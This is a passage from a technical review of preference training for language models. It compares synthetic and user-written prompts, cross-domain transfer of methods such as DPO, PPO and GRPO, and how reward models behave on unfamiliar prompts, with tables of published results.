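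Dong and colleagues made the earlier comparison in 2024, with SynPO. In their main result, a Llama-3 8B model reached a length-controlled win rate of 32.1 on AlpacaEval 2 after four rounds of SynPO, compared with 22.0 for UltraFeedback's preference data. A smaller test separates the effect of the prompts from that of SynPO's other changes, using 20,000 prompts from each source and one round of training.

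The test used two methods to build preference pairs. In SynPO's method, the starting checkpoint writes the rejected response, and a model trained to improve drafts writes the chosen one. In the other, sampling and ranking, the checkpoint writes five responses and a reward model picks the best and the worst.

| Prompts | Length-controlled win rate: SynPO pairs | Length-controlled win rate: ranked pairs | Raw win rate: SynPO pairs | Raw win rate: ranked pairs |
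|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 23.8 | 7.8 | 25.6 | 6.2 |
| Self-Instruct | 21.7 | 9.1 | 21.4 | 4.6 |
| SynPO | 24.3 | 9.2 | 24.5 | 5.3 |
| SynPO and UltraFeedback mixed | 23.4 | 14.2 | 29.4 | 6.9 |

SynPO prompts did better than UltraFeedback prompts on both length-controlled measures and worse on both raw ones. With 805 test prompts and a win rate near 24%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, which is larger than most of these differences. The result is closer to a tie, although Dong and colleagues present it as evidence that SynPO prompts are more effective. A tie is still useful to a developer, because the generator can write as many prompts as training needs. However, the generator learned from 18,000 UltraFeedback prompts, so it also depended on an existing collection. The mixture did best on three of the four measures, by a wide margin on two.

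*Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes PUGC, a method that starts from documents instead of prompts. It takes texts that people wrote for other readers, such as reviews and forum answers, and has a model write a question that each text could answer. A check discards questions that the text doesn't contain enough information to answer. The model being trained answers the remaining questions, and a reward model scores its answers using the original text as a reference.

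Tan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on prompts that their method, PUGC, derived from 60,000 user-written texts. The reward model used the same texts as references when scoring responses. The trained model had a length-controlled win rate of 35.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 26.6% after training on the same number of UltraFeedback prompts with the same reward model but no reference texts. When they ran PUGC without references, so that only the prompts differed, the win rate was 31.1%. About half of PUGC's lead therefore came from the reference texts, and the other half remained without them.

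The remaining 4.6-point difference still doesn't isolate the effect of prompt source, because the PUGC questions had passed a check and the UltraFeedback prompts had not. Omitting the check from the full method lowered its score to 28.9. Some of that loss may come from poor questions, and some from reference texts that no longer fit the questions. Using randomly chosen references gave a score of only 16.7.

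The quality of the model that wrote the questions made almost no difference to the score. Questions from Claude 3 Sonnet, a much stronger model, gave 35.7. Changing the reward model lowered the score far more than any change of prompts did. With Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model and no references, the score on PUGC's questions fell from 31.1 to 14.8.

PUGC's gains also depended on the topic, with improvements in general knowledge, history and letter writing, but not in maths, programming or summarisation. Tan and colleagues suggest that their documents contained too little of this material and that questions derived from the documents differ from the test prompts. The reward model was also weak in maths and coding.

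They also trained a model on questions derived from Goodreads book reviews and tested it on other book questions that Claude 3 Sonnet had written from reviews. Its win rate was 7 points higher than that of the PUGC model trained on general documents. All the prompts in this comparison were synthetic, and those most similar to the test questions gave the best results.

### More prompts, harder prompts or more varied prompts

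The number of prompts does little to explain most of these results. In the RIP study, gains from adding raw WildChat prompts began to level off at about 20,000 prompts. Enlarging the filtered set from 4,538 to 20,000 prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate only from 57.8 to 58.5.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found the same on a much larger scale at ByteDance. They added 5 million prompts, mostly from open sources, to their original 1 million and trained with PPO. Overall test scores were no higher than with the original set. The scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

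To find out why, Shen and colleagues looked at the rewards. Their reward model compares each response with a reference, which is a known correct answer for reasoning tasks and the best of several sampled responses for other tasks. A score above 0.5 means that the reward model rates the response as better than the reference. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references and contained patterns that the reward model overrated.

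Their remedy, Pre-PPO, normalises scores within each domain so that one subject doesn't dominate, then adds only the lowest-scoring 10% of prompts to the original million. Shen and colleagues also trained on coding and maths before the other tasks. Together the two changes beat PPO on the original prompts by 1.1 points in one of ByteDance's evaluations, so the gain can't be credited to selection alone.

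Pre-PPO keeps prompts with low scores, and RIP keeps prompts whose worst response has a high score. The two rules can agree on a prompt because their scores measure different things. A low score in RIP indicates that the response itself is bad, often because the prompt is unclear or unsafe. Pre-PPO compares a response with a strong reference, and a high score indicates that the response seems better than the reference, which is often a sign of an error by the reward model. A clear, hard question could pass both filters, while a stray line from a film script could pass Pre-PPO and fail RIP.

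Studies conflict more directly on whether the gap between chosen and rejected responses should be small or large. RIP favours small gaps. When Yu, Yuan and colleagues trained on the half of the WildChat prompts with smaller gaps, the average reward on validation prompts was 0.185, compared with 0.180 for the half with larger gaps and 0.183 for all the prompts. SynPO discards pairs with small gaps, which makes sense for its pairs because a small gap there means that rewriting the response hardly improved it. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues use the gap to measure difficulty, counting pairs with large gaps as easy, and note that earlier studies disagree about whether easy or hard examples are better.

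Some of the confusion arises because "difficult" can describe a prompt with many requirements, one that the model answers badly, or one whose responses are hard to rank. A prompt can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. *R.I.P* also tested a filter that kept WildChat prompts with many topic and intention tags, a measure of complexity. The filter lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 48.4 to 46.3 but raised Arena-Hard from 37.9 to 39.0 and WildBench from 41.5 to 42.4. Complex prompts seem to help on complex tests, though the gains are small.

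In maths and science, a prompt can be too hard. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on problems whose answers a program can check. They compared 893 hard problems from the existing s1k collection with 893 synthetic problems generated using those as seeds. The s1k problems raised average accuracy on four tests from 36.1% to 44.6%, and the synthetic ones raised it to 54.2%. The synthetic set had been filtered to drop any problem where the generator's answer differed from the model's most common answer over repeated attempts. This filter removes problems with wrong answers, but it also removes problems that are too hard for the model. When all of a model's attempts at a problem get the same score, they give no training signal, so a small model may gain more from problems it can sometimes solve.

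Generators are also supposed to add variety, and Dong and colleagues attribute SynPO's results to it. The evidence for this is weak. In the RIP study, a filter that kept only WildChat prompts that added a new tag scored lower than no filter on AlpacaEval 2 (40.1 against 48.4) but about 2 points higher on each of the other two benchmarks.

Variety among the seeds mattered somewhat more. *R.I.P* includes a generator, Self-RIP, which shows a model eight filtered WildChat prompts and asks it to write another. Drawing the examples from 256 seeds instead of 4,538 lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.6% to 50.0%. Filtering the generated prompts as well narrowed the gap, with win rates of 58.9% from 256 seeds and 60.2% from 4,538. A few hundred good user prompts may therefore be enough to guide a generator, at least for this benchmark.

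### User prompts on a test from the same source

Neither of CoT-Self-Instruct's two benchmarks consists of WildChat prompts, so they couldn't reveal an in-distribution advantage for training on WildChat prompts. Both also leave out much of what users type. Prompts from a generator that writes complete, demanding requests resemble Arena-Hard prompts more than random WildChat prompts do.

The RIP study did include a test, WildBench, whose queries come from the same source as its user prompts, WildChat. An appendix to *R.I.P* gives results for user and synthetic prompts that passed the same thresholds for the reward and length of the rejected response. All the models were trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

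| Training prompts | Share of 20,000 that passed | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 34% | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Self-Instruct | 81% | 58.3 | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| Self-RIP | 94% | 60.2 | 42.1 | 42.5 |

Self-RIP prompts lead by 3.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, the two sources are level on Arena-Hard, and WildChat prompts lead by 3.0 points on WildBench. The LMSYS experiment showed the same pattern. The WildChat model was trained on about a third as many examples as the Self-RIP model. When the filter also limits the reward gap, the WildChat model's WildBench score is similar, at 45.6, and it beats the Self-RIP model in all five of WildBench's task groups, by 2.6 to 3.8 points.

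WildBench scores can be used instead of reward to calculate how much of the gain from real prompts synthetic prompts retain. The starting checkpoint scored 33.1. Training on WildChat prompts raised the score by 12.4 points, and training on Self-RIP prompts raised it by 9.4, or 76% as much. Self-Instruct prompts retained 89% of the WildChat gain. Self-RIP prompts without the final filter led to a score of 44.8 and retained 94%. These shares are roughly similar to the 93% from the LMSYS test, although the judge, the models and the synthetic prompts were all different.

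The differences between the shares should be interpreted cautiously. The final filter removed only 6% of the Self-RIP prompts, yet it lowered the WildBench score by 2.3 points and raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 6.6. Such a small change in the training set should not affect the scores that much, so variation between training runs may explain part of the effect. It could also account for much of WildChat's 3.0-point lead.

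WildBench's developers also picked difficult and varied queries from WildChat, so the benchmark doesn't represent the fragments, one-line questions and unsafe requests that make up a good part of the traffic. User prompts might have a larger advantage over synthetic ones on ordinary traffic, because only user prompts include such material. They might also have no advantage there, if the training signal from such material is mostly noise, as RIP's results on raw WildChat suggest.

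The filter applied the same thresholds to both sources but discarded two thirds of the WildChat prompts and almost none of the Self-RIP ones, so the selection was not equal. A fairer comparison would keep the same number and the same fraction of prompts from each source, and train several models on each set. It would then test the models on an unfiltered sample of user prompts collected after the seed prompts, and report results separately for hard requests and all others.

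## Experiments that train in one domain and test in another

Switching between real and synthetic prompts often leaves the task the same, since both may be requests for a cover letter. Studies of domain transfer make a larger change, such as training a model to summarise Reddit posts and then testing it on news articles. A larger change makes losses in performance easier to distinguish from noise. Some of these studies also vary the training method and the starting checkpoint, which the comparisons of prompt sources mostly held fixed.

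The usual measure in these experiments is the generalisation gap, which is the win rate in the training domain minus the win rate in the test domain. The gap can be small because the model's improvement carried over to the test domain or because the model didn't improve in either domain.

### Early tests

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that nearly all early work on preference training tested models on the same kind of prompts they were trained on. They compared SFT, PPO and best-of-16, which samples 16 responses from the SFT model and returns the one a reward model scores highest. All three used LLaMA 7B, and GPT-4 compared their responses with reference responses.

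In the first experiment, the models learned to summarise Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. Best-of-16 did best in both domains, followed by PPO and then SFT. All three had lower win rates on news, by similar amounts. *Direct Preference Optimization* includes a test of the same transfer, in which DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference news summaries and PPO won 26%.

Kirk and colleagues' second experiment is more relevant to synthetic prompts. They tested the AlpacaFarm models, which had been trained on synthetic prompts from a version of Self-Instruct. The test prompts were new synthetic prompts made the same way, the mostly human-written prompts of AlpacaEval, and synthetic prompts that each contained several steps, often building on one another.

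The three methods had similar generalisation gaps between the synthetic test and AlpacaEval. In direct comparisons, PPO's win rate against the SFT model was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the synthetic test, so the advantage from preference training on synthetic prompts held on prompts that people wrote. But the experiment did not include a model trained on human prompts, which might have gained a larger advantage, so we cannot calculate what share of the advantage from human prompts is retained when training on synthetic ones.

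The multi-step prompts were a harder test than AlpacaEval, and PPO generalised to them much better than SFT did. Both the training prompts and these test prompts were synthetic. In this case, changing the form of the prompts mattered more than switching from synthetic prompts to human-written ones.

### A larger study of domain transfer

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested more training methods and more ways of adapting a model to a new domain. They trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, with SFT, DPO, KTO, PPO, GRPO and ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in one loss.

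The experiments covered three transfers between domains. In summarisation, the models were trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In question answering, they were trained on a Reddit forum about engineering and tested on one about cooking. In safety, they were trained on requests about cybercrime and tested on requests about violence and physical harm.

A moderation model checked the responses in the safety transfer. This kind of check can detect harmful text but can't distinguish a helpful refusal from one that only declines. In the other two transfers, GPT-5-nano judged whether a model's response was better than a human-written reference.

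The main training arrangements differ in where the news articles come in:

| Arrangement | SFT stage | Preference stage |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | Reddit posts with human summaries | Reddit posts with human preferences |
| Mixed SFT | Reddit posts and news articles with human summaries | Reddit posts with human preferences |
| Pseudo-labelling | News articles with a larger model's summaries | News articles with preferences made from those summaries |

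Pseudo-labelling is for developers who have prompts from the new domain but no preference data. A larger teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, writes three summaries of each article. Each becomes a chosen response, and the human summary that came with the article becomes the rejected one. For PPO and GRPO, a reward model learns from these pairs and then scores new responses.

Pseudo-labelling assumes that the teacher's response is better. When Karouzos and colleagues checked 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's response in 96.5% of the news pairs and 97.5% of the cooking pairs. However, GPT-5-nano also judged the final models, comparing their responses with human responses of the kind that training had rejected. Pseudo-labelling therefore trains a model for something very close to the final test.

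### Results on summarisation

The table gives win rates in per cent and generalisation gaps in percentage points.

| Training | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | Llama, gap | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news | OLMo, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | 41.78 | 39.14 | 2.64 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | 43.09 | 39.04 | 4.05 |
| DPO, source-only | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 40.74 | 41.70 | −0.96 |
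| GRPO, source-only | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 51.10 | 42.80 | 8.30 |
| DPO after mixed SFT | 87.72 | 68.50 | 19.22 | 87.78 | 66.90 | 20.88 |
| SFT, pseudo-labelling | 95.70 | 83.37 | 12.33 | 75.16 | 70.54 | 4.62 |
| DPO, pseudo-labelling | 95.79 | 78.50 | 17.29 | 80.16 | 72.26 | 7.90 |
| GRPO, pseudo-labelling | 87.16 | 80.19 | 6.97 | 73.45 | 68.89 | 4.56 |

With Llama, source-only DPO had a gap of 31.78 points and source-only GRPO a gap of 3.79. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods do best in the training domain but transfer poorly. KTO and ORPO had gaps of 17 to 38 points, depending partly on whether an SFT stage came first.

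But DPO and GRPO did almost equally well on news, at 58.09% and 58.78%. Their gaps differ because DPO did much better on Reddit posts. A developer who cared about both domains would have chosen DPO, but the choice would have mattered little for news alone.

The base model already had a gap of 29 points before any training. The gap compares win rates against two sets of references, so much of DPO's gap may arise because the news summaries are harder to beat. A better measure of transfer is how much preference training improved the starting checkpoint on the same news test. Starting from the Llama model with SFT on Reddit, DPO raised the news win rate by 22.0 points, GRPO by 22.7 and PPO by 23.6. All three methods therefore brought large and similar gains on news without using news articles at any stage.

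Mixed SFT raised the news win rate of the Llama DPO model by another 10 points, to 68.50%, even though the preference data still came only from Reddit. Including the target prompts in SFT can therefore partly make up for their absence from preference training, as it may have done in the LMSYS experiment.

The order of training also mattered. Llama reached 56.40% on news after SFT on news and then Reddit, but only 35.22% in the reverse order. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that late training on news damaged the summarising skill the model had learned from Reddit. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their result of 54.90% after SFT on news alone.

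### Where the two models disagree

Source-only DPO had almost no effect on OLMo, so its gap of −0.96 points between Reddit and news is not evidence of perfect transfer. Its win rate fell from 43.09% to 40.74% on Reddit and rose from 39.04% to 41.70% on news. After mixed SFT, DPO on the same Reddit preferences gave win rates of 87.78% on Reddit and 66.90% on news. A small amount of transfer would not explain the 47-point difference on Reddit itself, so the source-only run may have failed to train properly.

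Mixed SFT therefore reduced the gap for Llama and increased it for OLMo, while both models improved on news. Compared with source-only DPO, SFT on news alone followed by DPO on Reddit preferences lowered Llama's news win rate slightly, to 56.82%, and raised OLMo's to 60.40%. The published win rates have no error bars, and the random seeds were fixed, so it isn't clear how much of this difference between the models would persist in repeated runs. Pseudo-labelling gave the best news results for both models.

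In question answering, Llama's win rate after source-only DPO was almost the same on engineering (60.73%) and cooking (61.45%). Karouzos and colleagues suggest that clear, direct answers score well with the judge in both forums. However, DPO produced hardly any improvement that could transfer, since the SFT model had already won 60.74% on engineering and 60.08% on cooking.

In question answering, source-only DPO lowered OLMo's cooking win rate from 64.35% to 57.53%, while its engineering win rate changed only from 61.30% to 60.25%. Despite this drop in cooking, the resulting gap between the two domains is only 2.72 points because the SFT model had started out better at cooking.

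### Separating the teacher from the domain

Compared with source-only training, pseudo-labelling takes its preferences from a strong teacher instead of people, and its prompts from the target domain. To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues also used teacher-made preferences on the original Reddit prompts. The results below are for Llama with DPO.

| Training prompts | Preferences | Win rate on news |
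|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | People | 58.09 |
| Reddit posts | Teacher | 62.88 |
| News articles | Teacher | 78.50 |

Using the teacher's preferences on the same prompts added 4.8 points. Changing the prompts to news articles then added 15.6, so the domain accounts for about three quarters of the total improvement. The split might differ if the domain changed first, but testing this would require human preferences on news.

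In the last two rows, training with the teacher improved on the base model's 15.96% on news by 62.5 points when it used news articles and by 46.9 points when it used Reddit posts. Reddit posts therefore retained roughly 75% of the gain. This share covers all training after the base model, whereas the 93% in the LMSYS experiment covers only the preference stage.

The amount of data doesn't explain the advantage of news articles. The full news set had 287,000 examples, compared with 92,000 Reddit pairs. But with only a tenth of the news set, about 28,700 examples, DPO still reached 77.08% on news, and SFT, KTO and ORPO scored slightly higher than they had with all the data.

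This control supports using prompts from the target domain, whoever or whatever writes them. It is not evidence against synthetic prompts, because people wrote both the Reddit posts and the news articles, and only the preferences were synthetic. But changing the prompts also changed the responses. The teacher summarised the articles instead of the posts, and the rejected responses became news summaries, the same kind of text that the trained model had to beat in the test.

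Most of the benefit also came before preference training. SFT on the teacher's news summaries reached 83.37% with Llama, and DPO then lowered this to 78.50%. The comparison between Reddit and news prompts may therefore be better evidence about which examples a model should imitate than about which prompts it needs for preference training.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) proposes another way to use unlabelled target prompts, without a teacher. A reward model learns from labelled preferences in the source domain while also being trained to make its internal representations of source and target examples hard to tell apart. This is meant to help it apply the learned preferences in both domains. The method could suit developers who have logged user prompts but have preferences only for synthetic ones.

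### The loss of diversity

Pseudo-labelling achieved high win rates, but the responses were much less varied. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 news articles. They measured semantic diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between the summaries' embeddings, so a score near zero means the summaries have nearly the same meaning.

| Semantic diversity, Llama | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
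|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Mixed SFT | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Pseudo-labelling produced less diverse outputs than source-only training, with diversity falling to 0.07–0.08 for SFT and the offline methods and to 0.25 for GRPO. GRPO still won 80.19% of comparisons on news, slightly more than DPO, so a high win rate didn't require diversity as low as 0.07.

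Little variation between summaries of one article may be harmless or even useful, since a good summary should contain the same facts each time. Sameness across articles is more worrying. The DPO model used the same template to summarise articles about food trends, tourism on Greek islands and the rules of football. Each summary began "The article discusses", then reported what the author argued or advised, and often ended with what the article "also recommends".

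Kirk and colleagues had already found that PPO reduced diversity compared with SFT, mostly among responses to the same prompt and slightly across prompts. They tried a stronger KL penalty as a remedy, but it lowered both performance and diversity. Training on human preferences can therefore also narrow a model's responses, and pseudo-labelling seems to make this much worse by having the model copy one teacher.

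### What the ordinary judge missed

Win rates in question answering can hide a model's failure to adapt to the new forum. One user asked whether chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour or stop the dripping fat from smoking. The source-only DPO model answered like an engineer, explaining juices, smoke and flare-ups. After mixed SFT, the model wrote about stock and gravy. Karouzos and colleagues report that the ordinary judge often rated such answers as similarly helpful.

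They then gave the judge a different prompt, which described it as a culinary critic and asked for common kitchen terms, a professional culinary manner and no unnecessary engineering jargon. This domain-aware judge gave 3 to 4 points less to the source-only models that the ordinary judge had passed. Some drop was likely, because the new prompt named the fault to look for.

It is less certain whether users would mind the fault. In the turkey example, the engineer's answer addresses the question about smoke more directly than the answer about stock does. The human reference reply recommended putting potatoes under the bird, without answering the question.

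Human ratings provide only modest evidence that the ordinary judge is reliable. On 60 pairs from each forum, individual annotators agreed with the judge 62–80% of the time. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. By this measure, the judge was about as reliable as a person, but the raters were not required to have expertise in either subject and may have overlooked the same problems of style.

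A similar problem could arise if training on synthetic prompts made a model too formal for terse users. A judge asked specifically about tone would be more likely to notice the formality.

### Transfer between reasoning tasks

Other recent studies test transfer with reinforcement learning on maths, code and similar tasks. A program or an answer key usually checks the answers, so a judge's preference for a particular style does not affect the scores. These studies can show when improvement on one kind of prompt carries over to another, although they do not examine preference training in the sense used here.

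In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models' accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains they had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. One coding model gained 30 points on code but lost 23 elsewhere.

The 18 models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each of three domains, using GRPO with the same settings and 40,000 problems each time. Training on maths improved performance on code and vice versa, but neither improved performance on less structured tasks such as legal or medical questions. Training on those tasks did help with maths and code. GRPO may therefore not transfer well in general, despite its small gap in summarisation.

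How common a domain is in pretraining data may explain some of the difference. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that maths, code and science benefit from training on other domains, while logic, simulation and tables, which are less common in pretraining data, improve mainly from training on those same domains. Even in maths and code, training on other domains improved scores less on harder tests.

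*When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar divide. Training on logic problems raised a model's score on a logic test to about 97%, while training on most other domains left it at about 30%. If this explanation is right, synthetic prompts should help considerably with everyday user requests, because web text contains so much similar material. Requests in a specialised company format might need their own examples.

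The variety of the prompts may matter as much as the training method. SFT's reputation for memorising examples where reinforcement learning generalises comes largely from training sets that repeat the same instructions, according to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025). With more varied instructions, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tests. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that SFT generalises to new prompts when its data sufficiently cover the methods those prompts require. A generator that reuses a few sentence patterns could therefore reduce transfer even if its prompts cover the same topics as users' prompts.

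### How far the comparison with synthetic prompts goes

The change from Reddit posts to news articles is probably more severe than most changes from user to synthetic prompts, because it also changes what counts as a good answer. News summaries have their own conventions, such as a formal tone and many facts in few words, so a habit that suits a Reddit post can be wrong for an article. By contrast, the standard for a good cover letter is the same whether a user or a generator wrote the request.

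The training sets are also narrower, since Reddit posts cover only one task and one kind of text, whereas general sets of synthetic prompts cover many tasks. Given both differences, synthetic prompts could plausibly retain more than the 75% found for Reddit posts, as they did in the LMSYS experiment.

Synthetic prompts could still retain less than 75% of the gain. News articles and Reddit posts are complete texts with a clear task attached, unlike many user prompts. If a generator leaves out messier prompts, training on its output may retain little of the gain on those prompts, even when the average looks good.

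## How reward models behave on prompts they were not trained on

Preference training on real user prompts may help little if the reward model that scores the responses was trained on different prompts. For example, a user might type "make this shorter, sounds desperate" above a pasted cover letter. A reward model trained on complete, polite questions might score a page of advice about cover letters above a trimmed letter. Training on that prompt would then move the language model towards the worse response, and more prompts like it would reinforce the mistake.

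### The cost of replacing the judge

Online training with a learned reward model can miss most of the possible gain even when the prompts stay the same. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on the ground-truth judge's preferences between responses to their 120,000 LMSYS prompts, then used these models in place of the judge for online training. The table gives reward gains over the starting checkpoint, all scored by the judge. The online runs use RPO.

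| Model | Training | Gain on LMSYS test | Gain on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Online, scored by the judge | 0.376 | 0.302 |
| 8B | Online, scored by a learned reward model | 0.071 | 0.089 |
| 8B | Offline DPO on the judge's preferences | 0.219 | 0.217 |
| 70B | Online, scored by the judge | 0.447 | 0.321 |
| 70B | Online, scored by a learned reward model | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| 70B | Offline DPO on the judge's preferences | 0.336 | 0.255 |

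On the LMSYS test, the 8B model kept 19% of its online gain and the 70B model kept 8%. For the 8B model, replacing the judge caused a drop of 0.305, about 19 times the 0.016 difference between user and synthetic prompts.

Prompt shift can't explain this loss on the LMSYS test, because every stage used LMSYS prompts. Response shift is a likelier cause, because the reward model learned from the starting checkpoint's responses but then had to score responses from the model as training changed it. The published gains may also be overstated, because the judge's scores on validation prompts determined which checkpoint to keep. A developer without access to the judge might have kept a later one, since the reward model's scores kept rising after the judge's had begun to fall.

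DPO used the same preferences directly and gained three times as much with the 8B model. On public benchmarks, however, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that PPO with a learned reward model beat DPO on the same data by an average of 0.7 points across five preference datasets. The results may differ because of the range of responses in the training data. Several models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets, so a reward model trained on it may score responses more reliably when the language model's style changes.

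### Maths prompts and a reward model trained on general ones

Ivison and colleagues also tested PPO with prompts that differed from those used to train the reward model. They trained four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, one was trained only on UltraFeedback and the other on a mix of six datasets that included maths. They then used each reward model to score responses while training Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model, with PPO.

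The first target was the maths benchmark GSM8K, on which the starting checkpoint scored 46%. Ivison and colleagues compared prompts from the GSM8K training set, maths prompts from other datasets, and 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts. With the GSM8K prompts and a 70B reward model, the best score was 62%. But with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, both kinds of maths prompt led to worse results than the UltraFeedback prompts, even though the maths prompts were more similar to the test questions.

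A reward model can rank ordinary chat responses well by clarity and completeness. But two solutions to a word problem may look equally clear when only one has the right answer, so ranking them requires checking the arithmetic. A reward model that can't do this gives little useful signal on maths prompts, even if those prompts closely match the test questions.

In a second experiment, Ivison and colleagues added maths and coding prompts to the UltraFeedback prompts and drew about 61,000 from the combined pool. The table compares this mixture with the same number of prompts from UltraFeedback alone. Best-of-16 tests each reward model without any PPO training.

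| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K, UltraFeedback prompts | GSM8K, mixed prompts | All benchmarks, UltraFeedback prompts | All benchmarks, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, six datasets | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 56.5 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
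| 70B, six datasets | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

Mixed prompts lowered the overall average by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. On GSM8K they made little difference, even with the 13B UltraFeedback model. About 60% of the mixed prompts came from UltraFeedback, which may have limited the drop caused by unfamiliar prompts.

Every GSM8K score in the table is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests that the test had only 200 questions. If so, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A rise from 46% to 62% would still be clear, but the 4-point lead of GSM8K prompts over the best run on UltraFeedback prompts could be due to chance.

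Mixed prompts gave much worse results with another language model, a Llama 3 8B checkpoint. With the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, PPO on UltraFeedback prompts raised the overall average from 61.3 to 65.8, while PPO on mixed prompts lowered it to 58.9. The reasoning score fell to 40.6 with mixed prompts, compared with 60.8 for UltraFeedback prompts. Ivison and colleagues say only that mixed prompts did not help. A drop this large in a single run could be a training failure, so it isn't good evidence about the prompts.

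### Familiar and new prompts in logic

*Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals in RLHF* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) varied the PPO prompts while keeping the reward model fixed. Its method, MuseD, generates logic problems automatically. It starts from a conclusion, such as "All ALPHA are BETA", and repeatedly replaces a statement with two premises that imply it. The problems use Greek letters and invented nouns instead of the names of real things, so a model can't answer from general knowledge. A program scores each response by the share of the necessary steps it contains and by whether it reaches the right conclusion.

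The reward model was trained on about 15,000 comparisons from MuseD and 270,000 from UltraFeedback. Llama 3 8B Instruct was then trained with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts plus one of three sets of logic prompts. The first row is a baseline with no logic data in either the reward model or PPO. All figures are percentages, and the last column also includes a fifth public test, AR-LSAT.

| Logic prompts in PPO | MuseD, right conclusion | ProntoQA | LogicalDeduction | ProofWriter | FOLIO | Average of five public tests |
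|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 72.8 | 32.7 | 37.0 | 41.2 | 41.1 |
| 6,587 from the reward model's training data | 69.8 | 86.8 | 48.3 | 45.7 | 45.1 | 49.1 |
| 6,587 drawn from a pool of 20,000 | 67.6 | 81.8 | 39.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| All 20,000 | 75.9 | 67.2 | 32.0 | 45.2 | 48.0 | 42.3 |

Training on prompts from the reward model's training data gave a MuseD score 2.1 points higher than training on the same number of prompts from the larger pool. Li and colleagues suggest that the reward model scores responses to familiar prompts more accurately. The evidence is weak, because a difference of this size on 2,000 test problems is about 1.5 standard errors in an unpaired comparison, and which set gives better results varies across the public tests. The pool also seems to include the original prompts. If so, about a third of the "new" sample was familiar too, and the effect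 of using only new prompts may be larger than the table shows.

Using all 20,000 prompts raised the MuseD score by another 6.1 points but lowered the average on the public tests by 6.8. Li and colleagues blame overfitting to MuseD, which would normally do more harm on the tests that differ most from it. However, scores fell most on ProntoQA and LogicalDeduction, the two tests that they consider most similar to MuseD, and rose on FOLIO. A change in how the model formats its answers might explain the drop better, since bad formatting had already lowered the starting model's scores on these tests.

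Reward-model error may not have contributed to that drop. The same program generated all the logic problems, so the reward model may have scored responses to the new ones accurately. Tripling the number of logic problems also gave logic more weight relative to general prompts, which can worsen other skills even when the reward model scores every response correctly.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

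A more direct test measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses, without training a language model. Guessing would be right half the time. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) used this test to compare two kinds of reward model.

An explicit reward model gives a score through an extra layer on top of a language model. DPO trains no such layer, but its solution implies a reward that can be calculated from the trained model's probabilities:

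$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=u^\top h(x,y),\qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the model's vector representation of the prompt and response, $u$ is a vector of learned weights, and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels, as in the DPO loss.

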